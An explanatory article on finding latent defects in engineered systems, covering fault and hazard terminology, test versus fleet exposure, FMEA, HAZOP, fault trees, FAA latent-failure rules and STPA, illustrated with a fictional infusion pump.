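# Finding latent defects: hazard analysis before deployment and incident reporting after it

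## What latent defects are and why they outlast testing

A latent defect is a flaw in a system's design, manufacture or specification that is present at release but has not yet shown itself. The system passes its tests and works in service, sometimes for years, until a rare set of circumstances exposes the flaw. Such defects are common, and microprocessors are one example. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues note in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004) that engineers keep finding design faults in a microprocessor throughout its life, and that chip makers periodically issue new lists of these "errata".

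Before releasing a product, engineers look for latent defects by searching the design for dangerous states, which is called hazard analysis, and by reviewing and testing the product. After release, they collect reports of incidents (events in operation that caused harm or could have) and trace each one to its cause. Developers of AI systems have begun to borrow from both kinds of work.

### The basic terms

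*Safety*, a chapter in a textbook on machine-learning systems, illustrates the vocabulary with a delivery robot that drives along the pavement.

A *fault* is a flaw inside the system, such as a line of code in the robot's speed controller that treats a steep slope as level ground. The fault is dormant while it has no effect, and active once it produces a wrong internal state. A *failure* is the event in which the system stops delivering the service it should, as when the robot runs downhill at twice its proper speed. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm when combined with some condition in its surroundings. If the robot is going too fast and not recognising pedestrians, that is a hazard, though it does no harm on an empty pavement. An *accident* is the harmful event itself, such as the robot knocking somebody down. *Risk* combines the likelihood of an accident with its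 severity, so a broken hip every ten years may be a greater risk than a bruised shin every year.

One of these events does not always lead to the next. A fault may never cause a failure, and many failures hurt nobody. A hazard can also arise without any failure. If the designers chose the robot's top speed for dry ground, it may be unable to stop in time on ice even when every part works as specified. SEBoK's *System Safety*, part of an online guide to systems engineering, quotes the US military's safety standard, which counts potential conditions as hazards alongside real ones. Under that definition, an engineer can list a machine's hazards before anyone has built it.

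Industries define their own scales of risk. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for airliner manufacturers from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has five classes of severity: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. A catastrophic condition kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Conditions with worse effects must be rarer.

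### Three meanings of "latent"

Engineers and psychologists attach the word "latent" to three different things, each with its own remedy.

A latent defect is present from the day of release. If the flaw is in the design, every unit has it. A mechanic who inspects the delivery robots for wear will never find the faulty line of code in the speed controller, because each robot matches its design.

A latent failure, which some engineers call a dormant failure, happens to a component that used to work. The FAA defines it as a failure that is "not detected or annunciated when it occurs". For example, if a standby pump seizes while the main pump is running, nobody notices until the main pump stops too. The longer the time between checks, the more likely the standby pump is to have seized by the time it is needed. Suppose it seizes on average once in 100,000 hours, and a mechanic tests it every 1,000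 hours and replaces it if it has seized. The chance that it is seized at a random moment is about 0.5%. If the mechanic tests it only every 10,000 hours, the chance rises to about 5%. Regular inspection is the obvious cure for latent failures, although it is useless against design flaws.

Latent conditions are weaknesses in an organisation, such as understaffing or an untrustworthy alarm. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, likened them to "resident pathogens". They arise from decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, and can lie dormant for years before they combine with somebody's slip and a local trigger. Reason pictured a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving; an accident usually needs the holes in many slices to line up. He counted deficiencies of design and construction among the longer-lasting holes, so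 a latent condition can cause a latent defect, as when a schedule that leaves two days for each design review sooner or later lets a flaw through.

Older texts can be confusing because "latent failures" has two meanings. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues recount that Reason used the phrase in his earlier book for unsafe conditions higher up in the organisation. Aviation engineers use it for faults like the seized pump.

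### Test hours and fleet hours

Suppose a design defect appears on average once in 10 million hours of running. If the developer tests the product for 10,000 hours, which is more than a year around the clock, the expected number of occurrences is 0.001, and the chance of seeing the defect even once is about 0.1%. Once the product is sold, a fleet of 1,000 units, each running 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 3 million hours a year, so the defect should appear three times in ten years. If the rate is constant and the occurrences are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n), where n is the expected number. Over those ten years, n is 3 and the chance is about 95%.

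| Exposure | Hours | Expected occurrences | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test programme | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| One unit, ten years | 30,000 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| Whole fleet, one year | 3 million | 0.3 | 26% |
| Whole fleet, ten years | 30 million | 3 | 95% |

The whole difference comes from exposure, the amount of use over which one counts failures. To match the fleet's ten years, the developer would have to run 100 prototypes day and night for 34 years. Passing the 10,000-hour test puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit is far too high to rule out this defect.

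The owner of a single unit has a 0.3% chance of encountering the defect in a decade, and the few who do will probably take it for a fluke. Three events spread over 1,000 units and ten years look like a pattern only to someone who receives all three reports.

Aviation's terms for likelihood take the whole fleet into account. The FAA calls a failure condition "probable" if it is expected to occur at least once in the life of each aeroplane. A "remote" one will not occur on most aeroplanes but may occur several times across a number of them. An "extremely remote" one may occur a few times in the combined life of all aeroplanes of the type, and an "extremely improbable" one is not expected to occur at all in that time. The example defect, at three occurrences a decade, would at best count as extremely remote. Under the guidance, that likelihood is acceptable for a failure with a hazardous effect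 but not for one with a catastrophic effect.

The most quoted target in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a chance of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in 30 years. They did not find the requirement excessive, since the system is likely to be one of many safety-critical systems on board.

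Testing also changes which faults remain, because testers find and fix the frequent ones early and the rare ones stay. In the failure records of one command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total test time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution. That is once in 44 million hours, so the example fleet would meet any particular one of these faults about every fifteen years. But a large program may hold many of them, and fifty would cause three or four failures a year across the fleet, most of them new to the people who investigate.

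### Unforeseen triggers, wrong specifications and unfamiliar use

The calculation so far overstates what testing can find, because it assumes that an hour of testing resembles an hour of real use and that somebody watching a failure would recognise it as one.

An engineer who loads a bridge well beyond its rated weight learns how it handles every lighter load. Software can't be tested this way because its failures, according to Littlewood and Strigini, come from "specific, non-obvious combinations of events" rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. Twenty conditions that can each be on or off make about a million combinations, which a tester trying one a second would finish in 12 days. Forty conditions make about a trillion, which would take 35,000 years. Avižienis and colleagues call the input that triggers a dormant fault its activation pattern. They write that most of the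 faults remaining in large and complex software are "elusive", meaning that their activation depends on intricate mixtures of internal state and outside requests, which occur rarely and which engineers may be unable to reproduce even after a failure.

Testing also fails when the specification is wrong, because a system passes if it behaves as specified. People may recognise the behaviour as a failure only after seeing its consequences. *Safety* borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, a pressure tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable, meaning it bursts less often. But when it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse, and a relief valve on a thinner tank could do more for safety. If the specification covers only wall strength, testers will approve a thick-walled tank without a valve.

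Testing can also miss defects when it doesn't match the operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions that a system meets in real use. If the conditions that trigger a defect are ten times as common in service as in the test laboratory, 10,000 test hours are equivalent to only 1,000 hours of service for finding that defect. If the laboratory never produces those conditions, testing there can't reveal the defect. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers had no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, and they called it a truism that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from site to site.

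Machine learning makes this worse, because developers specify the behaviour of a learned component largely through its training data, and the data are always incomplete. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used on very different patients, such as military veterans or people in rural areas. Statistical learning tends to favour accuracy on common cases over accuracy on rare ones, so errors increase when the rare cases become common. Roads and hospitals are also "open worlds", where new kinds of vehicle or disease keep appearing, and no test set collected before release could have contained them.

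### From analysis to field reports and back

Safety engineers therefore arrange their methods in a loop. Analysts predict from the design which hazards could arise and how. Reviewers and testers check that the safeguards against those hazards exist and work. Operation then reveals some of what they missed. Investigators trace the cause and report it, and the analysts correct their analysis and look for the same flaw elsewhere. The National Academies list much the same steps for safety-critical systems, from hazard analysis through verification to monitoring in service. They consider feedback from operation a requirement for systems in open worlds, where developers have to detect what is new, collect data on it and retrain the system.

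The loop of analysis, reporting and repair can fail at any stage. *Safety* concedes that no hazard analysis technique guarantees that the analyst has found every hazard. The chapter recommends starting with accident reports from similar systems, so that the field record of one product can improve the analysis of another, but this depends on people reporting. Reason argued that an organisation that does not study its mishaps and near misses (incidents that could have caused harm but did not) cannot know how close it is to an accident. A fix can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except another long run without a failure arising from it.

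Even when reports reach the people who set the rules, correction can take decades. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) changed how manufacturers must analyse latent failures in airliners. Accidents, incidents and service difficulties had exposed a gap in the existing criteria, which dated from 1970 and under which the agency could certify an aeroplane in which one latent failure, combined with one further failure, might be catastrophic. Manufacturers must now limit the likelihood of such pairs, and must list the inspections that control latent failures among the aeroplane's airworthiness limitations. US accident investigators asked in 1999 for two of the rule's other changes, on rudders and jammed flight controls. The FAA commissioned a working group on consistent criteria in 2006, and the group delivered its recommendations in 2010. European regulators adopted them in January 2020,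 and the American rule took effect in September 2024.

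## Hazard analysis by failures and deviations: FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP

Engineers base a hazard analysis on drawings, a parts list and a description of what the product should do. They have three long-established methods. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they work out what happens if each part fails. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they work out what happens if each flow departs from the design. In fault tree analysis, they start from a possible accident and work backwards to its causes.

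An infusion pump, which pushes a drug from a bag through a tube into a patient's vein, is simple enough to analyze with every method. The pump described here and its failure rates are fictional. A nurse keys in a rate, and software drives a motor that squeezes the drug along the tube. The hazard is delivering too much drug, so a sensor measures the flow and a relay cuts the motor's power if the flow exceeds a limit.

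### Listing the hazards and setting targets

The analysts begin with a preliminary list of hazards. Under the US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), they draw on accident data, lessons from older systems of the same kind, and what they know about the people who will use the product. Similarly, in a functional hazard assessment, airliner manufacturers consider how each function of the aeroplane could stop or go wrong, without yet examining how the equipment works. The list may be short even for a complicated machine. The FAA's example is a system that predicts wind shear, whose software may be complex but whose failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and no prediction. The infusion pump's main function can go wrong in about as many ways: too much drug, too little, none, or something in the tube that should not be there.

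Next, the analysts rate the severity of each hazard. MIL-STD-882E has four categories (catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible), and a hazard that could cause a single death is catastrophic. An overdose can kill, so it belongs in that category. In aviation, "catastrophic" requires at least two deaths, and a failure that kills one passenger is only "hazardous". A team that borrows a target from another industry therefore needs to check how that industry defines its severity categories.

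The military standard also has six levels of likelihood, and a matrix combines severity and likelihood into a level of risk. A catastrophic hazard is a high risk if it is frequent, probable or occasional, a serious risk if it is remote, and still a medium risk if it is improbable, which generally means a chance of less than one in a million. The sixth level, "eliminated", applies only when the hazard no longer exists, which no amount of training or warning can achieve.

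The standard ranks remedies similarly. For the infusion pump, the best remedy would be a design that makes an overdose impossible, such as a bag too small to hold a dangerous dose. Changes that make an overdose rarer or milder, such as a motor with a lower top speed, rank second. Protective devices like the cut-off rank third, followed by alarms, then labels, procedures and training.

The FAA sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class of failure condition: about 10⁻³ for minor, 10⁻⁵ for major, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous and 10⁻⁹, or once in a billion hours, for catastrophic. The billion-hour figure comes from rough reasoning by the British Civil Aviation Authority during the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s the authority put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems. It therefore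 set a limit of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aeroplane had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit.

The FAA adopted this approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers because airliners designed this way have had an acceptable record, but it does not treat them as sufficient. If experience shows that a failure condition can occur, a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ does not make it "extremely improbable".

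These targets are also easy to confuse because the military standard describes likelihood over the life of an item, while the FAA counts by the hour. An infusion pump that runs for 20,000 hours and meets the FAA's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour has a lifetime chance of 1 in 50,000 of the catastrophic failure. If the military standard's "one in a million" refers to a lifetime, that chance is twenty times too high to count as improbable. The calculations below hold the infusion pump to the FAA's target for catastrophic failures.

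### FMEA: what happens if this part fails

In an FMEA, analysts list the parts of a system, the ways each can fail (its failure modes), the effect of each failure and how anyone would notice it. Many teams then score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A detection score of 10 means nobody is likely to catch the fault before it does harm. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, and the team deals with the highest numbers first.

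| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor driver | Transistor shorts | Motor runs at full speed | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| Battery | Loses capacity | Pump stops when unplugged | 6 | 5 | 3 | 90 |
| Cut-off relay | Contacts weld together | None until the motor runs away | 10 | 2 | 9 | 180 |

The FAA expects a properly formatted FMEA to help identify latent failures, and the detection column does so here. A welded relay produces no symptom, so it scores 9 for detection. Its severity score is debatable. FMEA deals with one failure at a time, so an analyst could reasonably write that a welded relay harms nobody, score its severity as 1 and get a risk priority number of 18. A severity score of 10 is justified only if the analyst is already considering a second failure.

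Critics of the risk priority number object to multiplying ordinal scores, which rank failures without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. In the table, the weak battery ranks above the shorted transistor, by 90 to 80. If the team had labelled its top severity 12 instead of 10, the transistor would score 96 and rank above the battery, even though the pump and the order of the severities would be the same.

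Multiplying the scores also hides important differences between faults, because the thousand possible combinations produce only 120 different products. If two faults are equally hard to detect, a rare and deadly one with severity 10 and occurrence 2 gets the same product as a frequent nuisance with severity 2 and occurrence 10.

In 2019 the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, dropped the risk priority number from their joint FMEA handbook. Teams still score severity, occurrence and detection, but they look up the combination in a table that gives a high, medium or low priority for action. The table gives most weight to severity and least to detection. The result still depends on the team's guesses. A fault that could kill comes out as low priority if the team gives it the lowest score for occurrence, which is an easy mistake to make with a latent defect that nobody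 has seen yet.

The FAA considers an exhaustive part-by-part FMEA infeasible for equipment built from modern microcircuits, so engineers often analyse functions instead. They might list "motor command too high" as a failure without examining every transistor that could cause it. They can make up for the lost detail by assuming the worst, for example that every failure of the motor controller leads to an overdose.

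Analysts also tend to list only the dominant failure modes. The FAA gives the example of an intermittent short circuit in the path of a monitored signal that the monitor fails to detect. In the infusion pump, a damaged sensor wire might short only when somebody moves the pump. If the FMEA lists only "signal lost" for the wire, and the software stops the motor whenever it loses the signal, the analysts will think they have dealt with the wire. Yet a brief short that produces a plausible but low reading would not trigger that stop.

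### HAZOP: what happens if this flow changes

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed HAZOP in the 1960s to study flows through pipes, and it suits an infusion pump well. The team applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", to each flow. Each word suggests a deviation from the design, and the team looks for causes, consequences and safeguards.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
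|---|---|---|---|
| No | No drug flows | Kinked tube | Missed treatment, then a surge when the kink clears |
| More | Drug flows too fast | Motor runs away, or gravity empties the bag when a nurse opens the pump's door | Overdose |
| Less | Drug flows too slowly | Leaking connector | Underdose |
| Reverse | Drug flows backwards | A second pump on the same line pushes its drug up the first tube | A surge of the second drug later |
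| As well as | Air flows with the drug | Empty bag | Air in the vein |
| Other than | A different liquid flows | Bag holds too strong a solution | Overdose at the correct flow rate |

Several of these rows lead to an overdose even though no part of the pump has failed. When a nurse opens the door, the motor releases the tube, and the drug can flow into the patient by gravity. The cut-off can't prevent this because it works by stopping the motor. The designers need a different safeguard, such as a clamp that closes the tube as the door opens. This hazard would be hard to find with an FMEA, which starts from a broken part.

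The kinked tube shows why the team should follow each deviation through to the end. With "no flow", the patient at first receives too little drug, but the motor keeps pushing against the kink and pressure builds up in the tube. When somebody straightens the tube, the patient receives the trapped drug all at once.

The fixed list of guide words makes a team less likely to skip words that seem odd for the equipment, such as "reverse" for a pump that only runs forwards. The team still has to supply the answers. If nobody in the room knows that nurses sometimes connect two pumps to one line, the team will write "no credible cause" next to "reverse". The team also has to choose which flows to study. It will consider what "more" would mean for the nurse's keystrokes only if it includes them as a flow of information from the nurse to the software.

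### Fault trees: what would have to go wrong

A fault tree has the accident at the top, in this case "patient receives too much drug". Below it the analysts draw the events that could cause it and join them with gates. An OR gate means any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above, while an AND gate means all of them have to happen. The analysts continue down to basic events, such as the failure of a single part, many of which they can take from the FMEA.

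*Safety* recommends switching between the two directions, and the HAZOP results show why. An analyst who had only looked at the motor would have drawn one branch. With the HAZOP table to hand, the tree has at least three branches under an OR gate:

- The motor runs away AND the cut-off has failed.
- A nurse opens the door AND the clamp sticks open.
- The bag holds too strong a solution.

Each branch is a minimal cut set, a set of basic events that is sufficient to cause the accident and includes no unnecessary event. The first two contain two events each, but the third contains only one, so a single mistake in the pharmacy is enough to cause the accident. The designers may add a safeguard, such as a barcode that the pump reads before it starts. Analysts can identify these sets from the structure of the tree, before they have any failure rates.

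To calculate the rate for the motor branch, suppose the motor runs away at 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours. The cut-off fails independently of the motor at 10⁻⁶ per hour, and nobody notices until the next test. A technician tests it every 1,000 hours and repairs it if necessary.

Just after a test, the cut-off is working. Just before the next one, the chance that it has failed is 10⁻⁶ × 1,000, or 1 in 1,000. The average over the interval is half of that, 5 × 10⁻⁴. An overdose needs a runaway while the cut-off is out of action, so the rate is:

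10⁻⁵ × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

That is five times the target of 10⁻⁹. Because data on component failures are imprecise, the FAA allows a calculated rate of up to about three times the target for catastrophic failures, but this rate is still too high. If the technician tests the cut-off every 100 hours, its average chance of having failed drops to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the rate of overdose to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. A motor ten times as reliable would reduce the rate by the same amount but would probably cost more.

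### Common causes

The calculation multiplies two probabilities, which is correct only if the two failures are independent. Suppose that the motor control and the cut-off run on the same processor. A software error occasionally freezes the processor with the motor at full speed and the relay closed, and this happens at 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in 10 million hours. The error is a minimal cut set by itself, so its rate adds directly to the total:

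10⁻⁷ + 5 × 10⁻⁹ = 1.05 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The true rate is about twenty times the first figure. If hospitals used 100,000 of these pumps for 2,000 hours each, the total would be 200 million hours a year.

| Assumption | Testing interval | Rate per hour | Overdoses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1,000 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| Independent failures | 100 hours | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1 |
| Shared software error | 1,000 hours | 1.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 21 |
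| Shared software error | 100 hours | 1.005 × 10⁻⁷ | 20 |

While the shared error remains, testing the cut-off ten times as often prevents about one overdose in twenty. The technician finds a working relay each time because the flaw is in the software.

The software error is as rare as the design defect in the earlier comparison of test hours and fleet hours, so the developer would probably never have seen it. The figure of 10⁻⁷ is therefore only an assumption, used to show how much such an error would matter. Engineers can use the records of other relays to estimate how often a relay will fail, but they have no comparable record for an undiscovered error in new software.

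For this reason the FAA does not ask manufacturers to calculate a failure rate for design errors. It relies instead on "development assurance", a planned programme of checks on requirements, design and implementation that becomes more rigorous as the possible consequences become more severe. The agency also does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by flight crew or mechanics, so a fault tree that followed its approach would give no probability for the nurse keying in the wrong rate.

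Analysts can still look for common causes, and the FAA describes three studies for this purpose. In a zonal analysis, they examine equipment installed close together. On the infusion pump, they might notice that the relay and the motor driver share a circuit board directly below the bag, where one leak could wet both. In a particular risk analysis, they trace everything that an outside event such as fire, lightning or leaking fluid would damage. In a common mode analysis, they look for shared errors of specification, design, manufacture or maintenance. For example, if a technician calibrates the flow sensor and the motor with the same faulty instrument, both will be wrong in the same direction.

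The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is. It treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. On an airliner, the shared processor would break this rule whatever its estimated failure rate. The designers could give the cut-off its own processor, power supply and software, although separate teams working from the same flawed specification may still make the same mistake.

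### Limits on latent failures

The FAA's 2024 rule addresses latent failures like the cut-off's unnoticed failure. The FAA wants manufacturers to eliminate such failures where practical, usually by adding a monitor that reports them as they occur. Where that is impractical, it prefers automatic checks, such as a self-test when the equipment powers up, to maintenance at long intervals. One accepted way to show that the remaining exposure is small enough is to keep the product of the failure rate and the time between checks at or below 1 in 1,000.

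If one latent failure and one further failure would together be catastrophic, the design must meet three numerical limits. The probability that the latent failure is present must not exceed 1 in 1,000. Once it is present, the rate of the further failure must not exceed about 10⁻⁵ per hour. The combined rate must be around 10⁻⁹ per hour or lower.

The FAA's worked example uses the full interval between checks, not the average, so the infusion pump's cut-off, tested every 1,000 hours, has a 1 in 1,000 probability of having failed. The motor's runaway rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour. Both figures exactly meet their limits, but their product is 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is ten times too high. The technician has to test the cut-off every 100 hours to bring the product down to 10⁻⁹.

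In the opposite case from the FAA's example, the active failure is so rare, at 10⁻⁷ per hour, that the combined probability of the two failures is only 10⁻⁹ in a flight of two and a half hours. Under the agency's guidance, the design is still unacceptable because there is a 4 in 1,000 chance that the latent failure is present. Without a limit on that chance, a manufacturer could offset a neglected backup with a very optimistic estimate for the main system.

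More frequent checks take more of the technician's time and can also introduce faults. The FAA accepts longer intervals between checks that would involve complex or invasive work beside the aircraft, because mechanics would be more likely to make mistakes there than in a workshop. A technician who opens the infusion pump's case ten times as often has ten times as many chances to leave the relay disconnected. If the pump tested its own cut-off each time a nurse switched it on, it would need fewer visits from the technician, and a failed cut-off would stay hidden for less time.

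ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, limits the proportion of latent hardware faults. Engineers exclude the faults that could violate a safety goal by themselves, then calculate what share of the rest, weighted by failure rate, would not stay hidden. This share is called the latent-fault metric. The standard suggests a minimum of 60%, 80% or 90%, depending on which of its three higher safety levels applies.

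If the infusion pump were part of a car, its motor would contribute 10⁻⁵ faults per hour that become obvious when the cut-off stops the motor, and the cut-off would contribute 10⁻⁶ hidden faults per hour. The metric would be 10/11, or 91%, which passes at the strictest level even if nobody ever tests the cut-off. A less reliable motor would score higher, because its visible faults would make up a larger share of the total. ISO 26262 also sets targets for the overall rate of dangerous hardware failures, and these would expose an untested cut-off.

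*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) describes how military projects can use the automotive standard to supplement the military one. Its premise is that MIL-STD-882E is less specific and provides little definition of the measures appropriate to each level of risk.

### Unlisted causes, wrong requirements and interactions

A calculated risk leaves out any cause that nobody has listed. Suppose the team had skipped the HAZOP and never thought of the open door. With tests every 100 hours and no shared software, the fault tree would still give 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If gravity emptied a bag into a patient once in a million hours, the true rate would be about 2,000 times higher, and nobody could tell from the tree. The maker of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that later gave patients massive overdoses, left software errors out of its fault tree. FMEA also misses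 failure modes that the analysts don't think of, and HAZOP misses causes that the team doesn't know about.

Wrong requirements are harder to find because each method starts from some description of correct behaviour. The National Academies note that safety analysis depends on correct and complete knowledge of the system and its constraints. Suppose an infusion pump's specification allows a maximum rate that is safe for adults, and a hospital uses the pump on newborn babies. An FMEA will not reveal the problem, since no part has failed. A HAZOP may miss it too, because a flow within the specified range is not a deviation. Whether a fault tree includes it depends on the wording of the top event. If "too much drug" means more than the nurse requested, the tree will omit a dangerous dose that the nurse requested and the pump delivered correctly.

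These methods can still miss harm caused by a combination of parts that each work as specified. Suppose the infusion pump restarts automatically after a kink clears, and another feature speeds up the motor to make up for lost time. Each feature is reasonable and passes its tests. But after several kinks in an hour, the pump could deliver most of the hour's dose in a few minutes, at a rate just below the limit that triggers the cut-off. An FMEA has no entry for this because nothing is broken. A HAZOP team might find it under the guide word "more", but only if somebody thinks of both features at once. A fault tree can represent the combination, but drawing the tree doesn't guarantee that an analyst will think of it. STPA, a newer method, starts from the commands that controllers such as the nurse and the software give, and the circumstances in which a correctly executed command would be unsafe.

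## Hazard analysis by control structure: STPA and its use on AI systems

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents that can happen while every part of a system works as specified. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example in which rental cars stopped Washington state's car ferries. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, as cars on a ferry do. The devices worked, so nobody could drive the cars ashore, and the ferries had to wait for tow trucks.

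The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed for a similar reason. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect landing so that the software could shut down the engines. The legs also produced false signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody wrote it into the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. But the programmers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. The software registered the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

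Leveson explains that older hazard analysis methods divide a system into parts or events, study each one and combine the results. This works if the parts behave the same way together as they do alone and don't influence each other through feedback. She argues that software and people break both assumptions. She therefore treats safety as a control problem, in which an accident happens when the people and machines in charge of a process fail to keep it within safe limits.

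She counts HAZOP among the older methods, along with fault trees and Reason's Swiss cheese model. STPA differs less from HAZOP than she suggests, since the HAZOP of the infusion pump found that the drug could flow freely through an open door with no part broken. But HAZOP's guide words apply to one flow at a time, and many of the accidents in the handbook involve several controllers acting on different information.

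### The four steps on an infusion pump

Suppose again that the infusion pump speeds up after a stoppage to make up for lost time. Nurses can also inject the same drug by hand.

**Losses and hazards.** The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as the death of a patient. Then they list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to those losses in the worst circumstances. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than seven to ten hazards, none of which should mention a component. An analyst who starts from a cause, such as "the relay's contacts weld together", will think mainly about relays. The hazard "the patient receives more drug than is safe for that patient" also covers a newborn who receives an adult dose from a pump working within its specification. The analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint, in this case that the patient must not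 receive more drug than is safe for that patient.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The diagram for the infusion pump has at least three controllers.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Prescribes the drug and the dose | Nurses' notes, test results |
| Nurse | Sets the rate, pauses the pump, injects drug by syringe | Pump's display and alarms, patient's condition |
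| Pump software | Starts, stops and speeds up the motor | Flow sensor, motor speed |

Each controller acts on a model of the process, made up of information and assumptions about its current state. The nurse's model is in her head, and the software's is a set of stored values. The software receives no information about the syringe, a gap already visible in the table.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts then take each command and consider four ways it could create a hazard.

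| Type | Example for the command "run the motor" |
|---|---|
| Not given | The software leaves the motor stopped when the patient needs the drug |
| Given | The software speeds up the motor to make up a dose that a nurse has already injected |
| Wrong time or order | The software starts the motor before a nurse has cleared the air from a new tube |
| Wrong duration | The software keeps the motor running after the patient has received the full dose |

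Running the motor is usually right, so each entry has to state the circumstances that make it unsafe. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to keep an entry even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work when it is needed.

Finally, the analysts identify loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might occur. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes four places to look: the controller's behaviour, the feedback it receives, the path its commands take, and the equipment it controls.

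A patient can receive the same dose twice even when every person and component does its job. Suppose the prescription is 60 mg an hour. A nurse pauses the pump for 20 minutes while the patient has a scan, so the patient misses 20 mg. Back on the ward, a second nurse notices the gap in the chart, injects 20 mg by syringe and restarts the pump. The software has recorded the same gap and runs the motor 50% faster for the next 40 minutes, which delivers the full 60 mg. The patient therefore receives 80 mg in 40 minutes, an average of twice the prescribed rate. This happens because the display did not show the nurse that the pump would catch up, and nobody entered the injection into the software.

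None of the three branches of the fault tree contains this scenario. The flow through the tube is below the limit that trips the cut-off, the clamp holds, and the bag contains the right solution. An analyst could add a branch that joins the injection and the catch-up with an AND gate, but both events are routine, so someone looking for things that break has little reason to list either. An easy remedy is for the pump to display a prompt before it speeds up, asking the nurse whether anyone has already given the missed dose.

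STPA does not produce failure rates. Analysts can rank scenarios by the severity of the loss, but they can't use the method to estimate whether a double dose is likely to happen once a week or once a century.

### How much more does STPA find?

Leveson and Thomas write that many evaluations have compared STPA with fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP, and that in all of them STPA found every scenario the other methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They add that in some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found the cause. But they give no numbers and refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops.

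One of the earliest large applications of STPA was to American missile defence. The Ballistic Missile Defense System joined radars, command centres and interceptors that separate programmes had developed, in some cases over many years. Each programme had its own safety work, but connecting the parts created new risks. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes how analysts filled in a worksheet for every command in the combined system, with an entry for each way it could be unsafe. They then searched requirements and design documents for evidence that the designers had ruled out or dealt with each possibility.

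A fictional interceptor system illustrates how the method finds hazards in which no component fails. The "fire enable" command lets a launch station accept launch orders. The fire control software sends it when an operator declares weapons free and the system has at least one active track (an object the radar is following). Operators choose the rules for marking old tracks as inactive. If an operator switches off all the rules, every track stays active forever, and an accidental "weapons free" will enable firing with no threat in the sky. In another scenario, a technician replaces a missile simulator with a live interceptor, and for a short time the software can still send the live launch station a command meant for a test.

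Pereira and colleagues report that the assessment gave managers what they needed to decide which risks to accept. They do not publish how many hazards the analysts found in the real system, and no second team analysed it with another method. Their paper therefore shows that analysts can use STPA on a very large system late in its development, but provides little evidence of how STPA compares with fault tree analysis.

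They also see an advantage in the analysis having a definite end. It is complete once the analysts have examined every command, whereas analysts using a fault tree must judge when to stop. But the analysis can miss hazards involving anything left out of the diagram. If nobody had drawn the syringe into the infusion pump's control structure, the analysts could have filled in every box without finding the double dose.

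According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) sponsored a comparison of six approaches to hazard analysis for digital control systems. EPRI concluded that no single method could deal with all the hazards of digital equipment in a nuclear plant, and suggested combining two existing ones. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories later developed HAZCADS, a procedure that uses ideas from both STPA and fault trees. For the infusion pump, such a combination might use STPA to discover the double dose and a fault tree to show how it adds to the other causes of an overdose.

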